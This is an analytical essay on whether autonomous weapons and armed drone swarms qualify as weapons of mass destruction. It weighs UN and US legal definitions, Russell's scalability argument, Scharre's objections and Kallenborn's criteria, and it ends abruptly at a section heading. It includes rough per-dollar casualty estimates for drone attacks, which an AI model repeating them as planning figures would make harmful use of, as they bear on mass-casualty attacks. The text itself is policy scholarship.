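# Does AI count as a weapon of mass destruction?

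## What is a weapon of mass destruction, and what depends on the label?

In 1948, a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons of comparable destructive effect. In everyday use, the term mostly means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Governments have adopted treaties, set up agencies and passed criminal laws to deal with these weapons, and they tend to treat their use as graver than the use of ordinary bombs, even when fewer people die.

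Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence now counts as a weapon of mass destruction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues this about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn argues it about certain armed drone swarms in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force. These swarms are groups of drones that communicate and coordinate their behaviour to pursue a shared objective. Other people have in mind general AI systems, used either as weapons or to help someone make one. Who is right depends partly on what the machines can do and partly on the meaning of "weapon of mass destruction", a term that predates the atomic bomb.

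### From Lang's speech to the 1948 definition

William Cosmo Gordon Lang, the archbishop of Canterbury, used the term "weapon of mass destruction" in a speech on 27 December 1937. He was talking about air raids on cities in Spain and China, according to the etymological entry *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon* (2025). Word historians disagree over whether he was using the term in its modern sense. In a 2023 thread on ADS-L, the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Bill Mullins rejected a possible 1934 newspaper example because it seemed to concern armaments in general, and he had doubts about Lang's use too. If Lang's use was the first, the term originally referred to large-scale conventional bombing, not to chemical or biological weapons.

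The UN used similar wording in January 1946. In its first resolution, the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and all other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The Assembly did not define the phrase, and "adaptable" is broad enough that it would cover a fleet of bombers.

Weapons of mass destruction had to be defined when the Security Council created a second body, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, to deal with all other weapons, because its members needed to know which weapons were outside their remit. Franklin A. Lindsay, an American adviser, suggested a definition based only on effect. According to TIME's *Armaments*, he would have counted any invention that could kill and destroy as widely as an epidemic or a great natural disaster. The Commission instead adopted an open-ended list in August 1948.

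Kallenborn credits this definition to the General Assembly and dates it to 1946, a year he repeats in a later essay, *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (2020). He has probably conflated two texts. *New weapons of mass destruction* (1977) and *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), both from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, attribute the definition to the Commission and date it to 1948, and the 1990 document reprints the wording. The mistake matters a little because the Commission was defining its own jurisdiction, not writing a binding rule. The definition gained its standing later, as diplomats kept returning to it.

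The definition first lists "atomic explosive weapons", which nobody disputes. It then lists "radioactive material weapons", now called radiological weapons, which scatter contamination without a nuclear explosion. It also includes "lethal chemical and biological weapons". The word "lethal" excludes tear gas and similar agents, but the Commission set no minimum quantity or number of deaths for these weapons.

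AI could qualify only under the last clause, which covers "any weapons developed in the future". A candidate must therefore be a weapon and be new since 1948. The incendiary bombs that burned Tokyo in 1945 don't qualify under this clause, despite the destruction they caused, because they were developed too early. The candidate must also be "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb "or other weapons" on the list. On the face of the text, this comparison depends only on destructive effect, not on how the weapon works, what it costs, whether a human picks the targets or whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

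The "or" in the Commission's definition makes it much easier for a new weapon to qualify. The weapon need not match the Hiroshima bomb, which by Kallenborn's figures killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. It could qualify by matching lethal chemical weapons, which killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War, out of more than 1.3 million casualties. The Commission did not specify whether to compare a new weapon with one shell, one attack or four years of war, how close "comparable" has to be, or who decides.

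### Type of weapon or size of effect

Later officials mostly wrote their own definitions. Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, collected them in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*. The 2012 edition contains over 40, most of them variants of five. Kallenborn, who cites a count of 20 from the US government alone, sorts Carus's material into six groups. The narrowest covers only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Another adds radiological weapons, and another adds both radiological weapons and high explosives. A fourth group counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only if they kill or destroy on a large scale. The two widest have no fixed list of weapons. One covers anything that causes massive destruction or death, and the other also covers massive disruption, which could include a cyberattack.

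Kallenborn points out that definitions of a weapon of mass destruction use only two criteria, the type of weapon and the size of its effect. Some use one or the other, and a few require both.

A definition by type is easy to apply, since anyone who can identify the agent can classify the weapon. But it gives odd results. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a pellet of ricin, a toxin. On a strict reading that pellet is a WMD, even though it killed only one man, while the conventional bombs used in the raids on Dresden and Tokyo are not. A list of types also doesn't explain why each type is on it, so it doesn't help classify new kinds of weapons.

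Defining WMDs by their effect solves that problem but creates others. The hijacked airliners of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, yet an airliner is not a weapon until someone decides to use it as one. A chemical plant that stores lethal gas could cause mass casualties if terrorists attacked it, so a test based only on effect would count the plant itself as a WMD. The test would also exclude some weapons traditionally counted as WMDs. Kallenborn describes radiological weapons as posing little risk of prompt harm, and thinks "mass disruption" suits them better.

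Carus himself treated the 1948 text as authoritative. It defines known weapons by type and unknown ones by effect. Kallenborn objects that this does not distinguish WMD from other weapons. Chemical and biological weapons can be as small as Markov's pellet, so a handgun could be "comparable" to the smallest of them, and the category would include every weapon.

This is about the least charitable reading of the clause. The Commission was comparing classes of weapon, so the natural comparison is with what chemical weapons do when an army uses them as intended. By that standard, handguns are not WMD. The objection is right, however, that the clause sets no threshold, so two careful people can agree on every fact about a new weapon and still disagree about whether it is "comparable". Kallenborn gets around this by asking why people separate WMD from other weapons and testing drone swarms against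 those reasons.

### What the label changes

The label has limited effect in treaty law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from putting nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" into orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 has a similar rule for the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. Neither treaty defines WMD, so any weapon newly classed as one would fall under both. Kallenborn sees this as a practical reason to settle whether drone swarms qualify, since drones need no life support and could be useful in either place. If he is right that swarms are WMD, the two treaties would stop states from stationing them in space or on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, but not from building them, selling them or using them over a city.

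The stronger agreements do not depend on the label. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty each cover a specific kind of weapon by name. So does Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Kallenborn lists radiological weapons among the resolution's subjects, but it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Unmanned systems count as means of delivery if they are specially designed to carry one of those three. The resolution does not cover a drone carrying ordinary explosives, even if the drone is called a WMD.

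The label could provide a model for international agreements and some political weight. Kallenborn compares the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which China, Russia and the United States never signed, with the agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which all five permanent members of the Security Council joined. He suggests that a new weapon raising the same concerns may need the same treatment. The label can also bring budgets and staff. After the Cold War, for example, the US Cooperative Threat Reduction program worked to stop WMD, and only WMD, from leaking out of the former Soviet Union.

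The label can also help to start wars. Critics of the term say that "weapons of mass destruction" made Iraq's supposed chemical and biological arsenal sound as dangerous as a nuclear one before the 2003 invasion. Kallenborn argues that polling on Syria shows their worry is unfounded. PBS reported that in a December 2012 Washington Post/ABC News poll, 17 percent of Americans favoured US military involvement in the Syrian civil war as it then stood, but 63 percent said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. The pollsters named chemical weapons specifically, so Kallenborn concludes that people were not confusing them with nuclear ones.

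The poll does not support so strong a conclusion, because nobody asked the same question with "WMD" in place of "chemical weapons" for comparison. In the pollsters' report, ABC News' *Few Back U.S. Military Role in Syria* (2012), support also rose to 69 percent if Syria attacked neighbouring US allies, which is higher than the figure for gassing civilians. Respondents seem to have become more willing to support intervention when the question named any definite provocation.

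The answers were also hypothetical. They were tested nine months later, after the US government had announced that Syria had used chemical weapons. ABC News' *Six in 10 Oppose U.S.-Only Strike on Syria* (2013) found that 36 percent of Americans supported US missile strikes and 59 percent opposed them. If allies such as Britain and France took part, support rose to 46 percent and opposition fell to 51 percent. ABC News read the result as the public rethinking its earlier view, although the earlier question was about "involvement" rather than a unilateral strike. President Obama had called chemical weapons a red line but did not strike, while President Trump ordered strikes in 2017 and 2018. The use of a recognised WMD can therefore sometimes move leaders and voters towards force, but it is unclear how much of that is due to the name.

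### How far national law stretches the term

American prosecutors use a much wider definition than diplomats do. Title 18, section 2332a of the U.S. Code (2020) makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. Its definition includes "any destructive device as defined in section 921", a section of federal firearms law. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News* lists the section 921 devices as explosive, incendiary or poison gas bombs, grenades, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and certain missiles. Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two Boston Marathon bombers of 2013, with using a weapon of mass destruction after his homemade bombs killed three people.

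Someone who uses a drone carrying a single grenade to attack a person in the United States can be guilty of using a weapon of mass destruction. A grenade is a destructive device under section 921, and a destructive device is a WMD under section 2332a. If the attack also has the link to interstate commerce or another federal interest that the statute requires, the attacker faces up to life in prison, or the death penalty if the victim dies. The grenade is a WMD with or without the drone, so making the drone autonomous or adding a thousand more drones would not change the label.

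Another section of the U.S. Code, *50 USC 2302*, leads to the opposite answer. Its definition, which applies to the chapter on defence against WMD, covers only weapons that are intended, or able, to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" by means of toxic chemicals, disease or radiation. A drone carrying one grenade would harm too few people and uses explosives, so it fails both tests. Ten thousand such drones could harm enough people, but they still wouldn't qualify because they use explosives. Under the 1948 definition, the single drone is clearly not a WMD, while the status of the ten thousand is at least debatable. Anyone who claims that a drone "is legally a WMD" should therefore say under which law.

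In the most recent extension of the label, President Trump designated illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its core precursor chemicals as WMD on 15 December 2025. He did so in the White House's *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), which became Executive Order 14367 in the Federal Register. His reasons draw on both principles, type and effect. He argued that fentanyl is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" and that overdoses have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. He added that organised adversaries might turn it into a weapon for large-scale attacks.

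Only that last reason resembles anything the Commission had in mind in 1948. The death toll is enormous, but it comes from many separate sales over many years, by dealers who mostly don't want their customers to die. If we count harm that way, cigarettes also qualify. Including precursors is also odd, because it classifies an ingredient as a weapon. A similar extension of the label, from a weapon to whatever helps someone make it, comes up with general AI systems.

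An executive order cannot change section 2332a, and this one directs agencies to act within existing law. It tells the Attorney General to pursue prosecutions and heavier sentences, the military to add fentanyl to its plans for chemical incidents at home, and the Department of Homeland Security to target smuggling networks using intelligence meant for WMD and nonproliferation. The Brookings Institution commentary *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* found it unclear how the administration would use the designation, but described it as a basis for longer sentences and military action abroad. An expert told PolitiFact that the designation could be a "political hook for military action", but that presidents already claim so much power that they hardly need one. The Brookings commentary also warns that if governments keep adding things to the class, they may weaken controls on the nuclear,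 radiological, chemical and biological weapons already in it.

### New types of WMD at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly regularly considers a resolution on the weapons that the 1948 clause anticipates. Belarus has sponsored it every three years since 1996. *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017) states the Assembly's determination to prevent new types of WMD, as defined in 1948, and asks the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to keep the matter under review. It does not mention AI. The item returned in 2020 and 2023. For the session that opened in September 2026, Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the country planned to submit its "traditional" draft again, a description that does not suggest major changes.

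At the United Nations, states currently discuss AI weapons alongside conventional weapons such as guns and landmines. In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a new resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists it among eight resolutions on conventional weapons. The committee dealt with three drafts on weapons of mass destruction separately. The full Assembly adopted the text that December, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), under the broad agenda item "General and complete disarmament". An agenda heading is not a legal ruling, and states could move the subject if they came to see it differently.

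## Are autonomous weapons WMD because they scale?

In *Robots in war*, a January 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell predicted that some autonomous weapons would form a new class of WMD because they are "scalable", meaning that their owner can do more harm just by having more of them. Rifles don't scale in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to carry them, and an army that size needs more or less a whole state behind it. Only a few people would be needed to buy and program a million autonomous weapons. If Russell is right, the United Nations is discussing some autonomous weapons under the wrong heading.

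Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If every weapon needs a human operator, the number a group can use at once depends on how many operators it has.
2. An autonomous weapon needs no operator, so that limit disappears.
3. A small group can therefore kill as many people as it can buy weapons for.
4. A weapon that lets a small group kill on that scale is a weapon of mass destruction.
5. So autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction.

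Working without an operator isn't enough to make a weapon a WMD. Landmines need no operator once they are laid, and armies have laid millions of them, yet they count as conventional weapons. But a mine stays where it is until someone steps on it, and Russell's argument also requires a weapon that can go and find people.

Russell spends the least time on the fourth step, the meaning of the term. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), he calls it self-evident that if someone can wipe out a million people by typing a command and pressing return, "that's a weapon of mass destruction". He is right about that case under the 1948 definition, but a new weapon that killed a million people would qualify whether one person or a whole army launched it.

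The size of the group also matters because it affects who could get such a weapon. Russell compares autonomous weapons with biological ones. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them three years later, convinced that they would make the United States less safe. Russell hopes governments will reason the same way about autonomous weapons.

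His conclusion applies to cheap, small weapons that find and attack people, not to every autonomous weapon. He accepts that an autonomous submarine is not a WMD, because it operates where there are few civilians, and he thinks a ban on small anti-personnel weapons alone could prevent swarms from being used as WMD.

### The film and the later statements

By 2017 Russell thought that he and his colleagues weren't getting this across. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Crowder (2017) that a senior US defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer network in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never been worried about that. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and the effects company Space Digital turned it into *Slaughterbots*, keeping little of what he had written. The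 Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, paid for the film.

The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, and it kills a mannequin on stage. Unknown attackers then use the same product against members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones are all computer-generated, though Russell says many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The film premiered at the UN's weapons talks in Geneva in November 2017. It had over 2 million views by late December and over 70 million across social media by the end of 2018. The Institute ran a second *Slaughterbots* campaign in 2021.

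Russell told Crowder that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons become WMD automatically "because you can launch as many as you want". He compared them with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same job as often as necessary. He conceded that anyone using a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, because human pilots are still better at it. Autonomy becomes necessary, he said, only with tens of thousands of drones.

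The argument had hardly changed by June 2023, when Russell gave evidence to the UK House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee. In the transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), he says that one person or a small group could launch "as many weapons as they can afford". He said tens of thousands of them, or conceivably millions, would be as lethal as a hydrogen bomb. He expected them to spread like small arms, and said that about 100 million AK-47s alone are in non-government hands. He imagined a price as low as a landmine's, about £6. He also thought they would be more useful than nuclear weapons, because an attacker could select victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would leave no radioactive wasteland.

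### What scaling means in numbers

A simple model makes the third step of the argument more exact. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

deaths = weapons launched × share that get through × deaths per arrival

Autonomy removes one limit on how many weapons an attacker can launch, but it doesn't determine what share of them get through defences or how many people each of those kills. A weapon is scalable in these terms if doubling the number launched doubles the deaths. That holds only if the other two numbers stay the same, and they might not. A large attack could overwhelm a defence that would have stopped a small one, but people also take shelter once they know what is happening, so weapons that arrive later would each kill fewer people.

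Once the number of operators no longer limits how many weapons can be used, money does. In 2017 Russell said in Synced's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons & Info-Wars* that mass-produced micro-drones cost $20 to $50 each. If every drone arrived and killed one person, $1 million would buy enough drones to kill 20,000 to 50,000 people.

Figures from the war in Ukraine imply far fewer deaths per dollar. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes in *AI Frontiers* that the small attack drones now in use cost about $500 each and that 75 percent of some types never reach their targets. At those rates, $1 million buys 2,000 drones, of which 500 arrive. If each of those kills one person, 500 people die, which is 40 to 100 times fewer than the 2017 price implies. Killing 100,000 people, which is within the range of estimates for Hiroshima, would cost $200 million instead of $2 million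 to $5 million.

The two prices are for different weapons. Russell's was for mass-produced micro-drones, which nobody was selling as a finished weapon. The $500 drone is bigger, usually has a human pilot, and attacks soldiers who are expecting it. An undefended city would stop fewer drones than an army does, and smaller drones could be cheaper to make. But some drones that arrive kill nobody, and equipment for autonomy would add to the price. The difference still affects who could carry out such an attack, because some terrorist groups could raise $2 million, but mostly only states could raise $200 million.

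### Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticized the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. He agreed that the technology to build such a drone existed. But he wrote in the article's opening that the film worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, posted that opening as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He judged four assumptions behind the film "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018).

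Russell, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, answered Scharre's objections point by point in the same magazine. Russell has also addressed these four issues in interviews and in his evidence to the Lords.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as WMD. Russell's argument doesn't depend on governments intending that. In a Breaking Defense interview from about 2019 that also quotes Scharre, Russell said that legal mass production could make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles. An army might order the drones for ordinary fighting, and anyone who later obtained enough of them could carry out a massacre. He therefore wants a treaty to target factories, since he thinks the software will spread whatever governments do.

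The salesman in the film boasts that nothing can stop his drones. Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce". He said the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or trap small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Earlier that month, Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure, though he said some might be classified. He said the navy's laser could deal with only one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might happen.

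The war in Ukraine provides evidence against both positions. If three quarters of some types of drone fail to arrive, defences work, and nets similar to chicken wire now cover miles of Ukrainian road. Yet Choussat attributes 80 percent of the casualties in the war to drone strikes. A defence can stop most drones and still fail if they are cheap enough to send in large numbers. The failure rate also slightly overstates how well defences would work against autonomous weapons, because much of it comes from jamming, which works on drones that depend on a pilot's signal or satellite navigation but would be less effective against a drone that steers itself.

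Scharre accepted that nobody can keep the underlying technology from terrorists, who could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, but he disputed the claim that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from them. Russell counters with the AK-47, a military weapon that terrorists do obtain. The comparison is fair for a weapon as cheap and simple as a rifle, but much weaker for one that costs more or needs upkeep.

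Scharre also doubted that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell argues that the machines would do much of the coordination, so the same few people could launch ten weapons or ten thousand. The attackers would still have to acquire, store and move ten thousand weapons without anyone noticing. Russell comes close to agreeing with Scharre on manufacturing. He told the Lords that he doubted ISIS could have set up a factory to make millions of these weapons. He also said that a group converting small numbers of civilian drones would gain nothing from autonomy.

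Scharre published the last article in the exchange in February 2018. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reproduces its opening, in which he wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will play out. He attributed this to sociology, politics and the way institutions react to technology as much as to science and engineering. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi oil tanker. Scharre expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, with the drones eventually cooperating as swarms, but he did not expect them to reach a scale at which it would be reasonable to speak of WMD.

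He has been right so far. Three years after the film, a critic of Aguirre noted in a comment on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that nobody had publicly built the drones shown in the film, despite claims that they were cheap and feasible. Reports of autonomous attacks on people have involved far smaller numbers, and even those reports are disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Turkey's ambassador told the Geneva talks in 2023 that the Kargu had never been autonomous and that nobody had ever claimed it was. But Russell had kept a copy of the manufacturer's original advertisements, which claimed the drone was autonomous.

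### Does mass killing need less autonomy?

Choussat explains the absence of slaughterbots without assuming they are hard to build. Most attack drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, with software taking over only for the last part of the flight, because machines struggle to choose targets on a battlefield. They have to tell camouflaged allies from enemies, ignore decoys, expect defences and find the weak points of armoured vehicles. A drone meant to kill civilians at random only has to recognise a person and reach them. Choussat cites a similar remark by Ukraine's Azov brigade that an attacker who doesn't mind killing civilians can target anything that moves.

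A weapon needs less autonomy to carry out a massacre than to be useful in war, and Choussat thinks that lower level of autonomy already exists or very nearly does. He thinks most countries have had no reason to put the parts together, because armies want weapons that discriminate between targets. He expects that to change first among rogue states, which might want a cheap deterrent or a weapon to give to terrorist proxies. The United States and China would gain little, since they already have nuclear weapons.

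This argument avoids the complaint that slaughterbots are science fiction, because its drones can be much less capable than the film's. But it is weaker than the film's argument in another way, because it gives up the selectivity that Russell thought made these weapons more useful than nuclear ones. Someone willing to use a drone that attacks anyone it finds could choose from many other indiscriminate ways of killing people.

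Readers made this objection when Choussat posted the essay on a forum as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One wrote that ordinary weapons can also wipe out whole populations if an army uses them indiscriminately, and asked what was new. Choussat answered that national security officials are slow to imagine new uses for existing technology, and that many people who accept that cheap drones are possible have never worked out the consequences. He also listed advantages particular to drones: governments can't easily restrict the components, buyers can claim a civilian or conventional purpose, and drones are more precise than chemical or biological weapons. In the essay, he argues that chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city and that biological weapons endanger the side that uses them, while a drone swarm could besiege one city without spreading beyond it.

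Only part of this answers the objection. Ordinary bombs do scale, as the bombing of Tokyo showed in 1945, but Russell says a bombing campaign differs because it needs aircraft, crews and bases. Those requirements do limit who can attack. However, the 1948 definition leaves out those bombs only because they predate it, and it gives no reason to exclude a newer weapon that did the same damage.

Other readers said that cheaper ways to kill at random already exist. A state can bomb or starve a city, and a terrorist can use a rifle or drive a truck into a crowd. Choussat conceded that a truck may well be easier for terrorists than a swarm. But he replied that a truck cannot threaten a meaningful fraction of a major city, and that a weak state would be paying for the ability to make that threat. His reply holds for deterrence but is weaker for the danger shown in the film, in which terrorists do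 the killing.

The last objection was that terrorists would struggle to build such a weapon in secret. Building and testing it would take skilled engineers, money and many failed attempts, and intelligence services watch terrorist groups closely, especially when their plans involve a lot of people. Choussat agreed that terrorists would not be the first to build the drones. He expects them to buy or smuggle them, as they do guns, once several large militaries have made them standard goods. One reader doubted this would ever happen, because the software would remain difficult even when the parts were cheap. Choussat thought the software problem could be solved but declined to explain why in public.

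His scenario therefore relies on the same assumption as Russell's, that states will make these weapons in bulk and then lose control of some of them. That assumption is unnecessary if a government builds a swarm as its own deterrent. Of Scharre's four objections, only those about mass production and defences apply to that case.

### Swarms against existing WMD

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked whether autonomous weapons could cause at least one million deaths, across several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. This threshold is much higher than the one a weapon must meet to count as a WMD. They thought most, if not all, near-term systems were unlikely to reach it on their own. They also thought terrorists probably could not scale up an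 attack that far and would struggle to prepare it undetected. They judged that production limits and costs left swarms in general "uncompetitive with extant systems for mass destruction".

They saw much more danger in using AI in and around nuclear weapons. *AI in military decision-making* (Garcia, 2025) also ranks integrating AI into nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk from military AI.

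A weapon can fail the million-death test and still be a WMD. The Hiroshima bomb would fail it, as would all the gas used in the First World War. The finding about cost is more relevant to the label because it bears on whether anyone would choose a swarm over other means of mass destruction. The chapter records a disagreement about this finding, citing Aguirre's suggestion that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima for less money and with fewer obstacles than a nuclear strike on that scale. He adds in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* that governments may be more willing to use swarms first.

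The value of a swarm depends largely on what weapons the buyer already owns. A nuclear power would gain little from one. A state without nuclear weapons would compare the swarm with a nuclear programme, which costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide from foreign intelligence. Even if the swarm cost several times the $200 million in the illustration, it would still be cheaper.

Drone production in 2025 and 2026 weakens the chapter's argument about production limits. If small drones cause most of the casualties in a major war, industry can clearly make them in very large numbers when governments pay for them. But *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a US plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations by late 2025.

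The cost objection has held up better, at least for a global catastrophe. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* gives several conditions for drones to become a risk of that size. One is a price below $1 each, and the $500 drone costs 500 times that limit. Another is that militaries adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. The factories supplying the war in Ukraine mostly make drones for human pilots to fly at soldiers and vehicles. A government could probably order enough drones of a different kind to threaten a city, but it would have to want such a weapon, which is the first thing Scharre doubted.

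## Does any drone swarm meet the criteria for a WMD?

Russell's argument covers any cheap autonomous weapon that finds and kills people. In his study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, Kallenborn argues more narrowly that drone swarms in general are not WMD but armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) are. These swarms move and pick their targets without human control.

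Kallenborn doesn't count a large group of drones as a swarm unless the drones communicate with each other. He calls groups that don't communicate "drones en masse". Examples are the thousand drones that formed the Olympic rings at the 2018 Winter Games, which followed a preset programme, and the 13 homemade drones that attacked Russian forces in Syria. When he wrote, he knew of no true swarm that had attacked anyone.

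### Three reasons for separating WMD from other weapons

Because the official definitions conflict, Kallenborn sets them aside and asks why governments have separate agencies and policies for WMD. He finds that WMD differ from other weapons in how much harm they do, the moral objections they raise and how they injure people.

He thinks swarms can do enough harm to qualify, because their owner can always add more drones. A swarm of 10,000 with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any threshold for mass casualties. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he points out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 at once in 2018. But those were light shows, which didn't require the drones to find targets together, and he names coordination as the main limit on a swarm's size. The largest American military test he cites involved 103 small, unarmed drones.

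The moral objection to WMDs concerns discrimination, the duty to tell military targets from civilians. Wind can carry chemical and biological agents off target, and a nuclear blast is too big to spare the civilians around it. Kallenborn quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who wrote that conventional bombing need not be as indiscriminate as the raids on Dresden and Tokyo, whereas a WMD seems by its nature "geared to violation of the principle of discrimination". A swarm whose operators approve each target is no less discriminate than a long-range missile, so only fully autonomous swarms fail to meet this principle.

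A drone swarm fails to distinguish lawful targets from other people because it must tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps through rain or smoke, and then judge whether the person holding the rifle can lawfully be attacked. That person may be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to be a lawful target. Mobility makes mistakes more dangerous. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret can select its own targets, but it is fixed in place in the demilitarised zone, where there are few civilians. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which would threaten hardly anyone unless it were given wheels and could reach a research station.

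Kallenborn concludes only that AFADS will be indiscriminate "in the near term", and accepts that better technology could reduce the problem. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually discriminate better than soldiers, partly because they are expendable and can take the risk of holding their fire. Kallenborn replies that robots are also valuable, so armies won't be so willing to lose them, and that several of Arkin's other points assume near-human judgement.

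The way drone swarms injure people doesn't qualify them as WMD. Traditional WMD harm people through poison, disease or radiation, often long after the attack, and defending against them takes special equipment such as protective suits and radiation detectors. Drones instead use bullets and explosives. A swarm could carry a chemical agent, but the agent would then be the WMD.

AFADS therefore meet two of the three criteria, and Kallenborn classifies them as WMD. He adds that any autonomous weapon able to cause mass casualties could qualify for the same reasons, so it hardly matters whether the drones form a swarm. In his July 2020 essay, he describes one extra danger of communication between drones, which is that one could mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and pass the error on to the rest. But thousands of separate drones running the same software might all make that mistake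 too.

### Do two criteria out of three suffice?

Kallenborn doesn't explain why meeting two criteria is enough. This is a problem because the criterion that swarms fail is the only one that all traditional WMD meet. By his own account, radiological weapons can't easily cause mass casualties, and the ricin pellet that killed Georgi Markov was neither massive nor indiscriminate, but both count as WMD because of how they injure people.

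He could appeal to the 1948 definition, which doesn't depend on how a new weapon works, but it doesn't depend on whether the weapon can discriminate between targets either. If only destructive effect matters, a big enough swarm under full human control is also a WMD, and he can no longer single out autonomous swarms.

A definition that combines harm with indiscriminateness is also too broad, because landmines, which kill soldiers and children alike, would meet both criteria. Armies can put immobile weapons where civilians rarely go, as Kallenborn argues, but landmines have still killed a great many civilians.

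The criteria may have to depend on what the label is for. Kallenborn comes close to this view when he writes that a government agency that develops protective suits has no reason to take on drone swarms, while one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism does.

### A WMD until the next software update

If he is right, better targeting software could stop a swarm from being a WMD without any change to its drones or explosives. No recognised WMD loses its status this way. An accurate weather forecast might help an army keep nerve gas away from a village, but the gas would still be a chemical weapon.

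A weapon's status can depend on something an inspector can't see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, chlorine is an industrial chemical or a chemical weapon depending on what its owner intends to do with it. The status of AFADS, though, would depend on a standard that nobody has set. Kallenborn doesn't specify how few mistakes a swarm must make to count as discriminating, or whether to compare it with an ideal soldier or a frightened young one.

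His timescale is also out of date. He quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who in 2012 expected machines to achieve only limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Image recognition has improved much faster than that. Judging whether the man with the rifle is trying to surrender is a harder problem, which better cameras won't solve.

*Slaughterbots*, the film that opens the study, causes more problems for the moral criterion. Its drones recognise faces and kill the people they were sent to kill. When Kallenborn writes that current technology can't discriminate, he makes an exception for "specific pre-defined targets", and a student whose face is in a drone's memory is such a target. By his criteria, the film's drones would meet only one of the three and would not be WMD. The same is true of drones that reliably select victims by ethnicity, which he fears could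 become tools of genocide.

Such killings would still be crimes, because the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians as well as indiscriminate ones. But the fault would lie in the attacker's choice of victims, not in the weapon's inability to tell people apart. A test can't be right if it counts a swarm that targets poorly as a WMD but one that kills chosen civilians efficiently as a conventional weapon. A better test would be how easily a weapon lets its owner kill large numbers of civilians, but that is mostly the degree-of-harm criterion again, and it leads back to Russell's argument about scale.

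### How many drones make a WMD?

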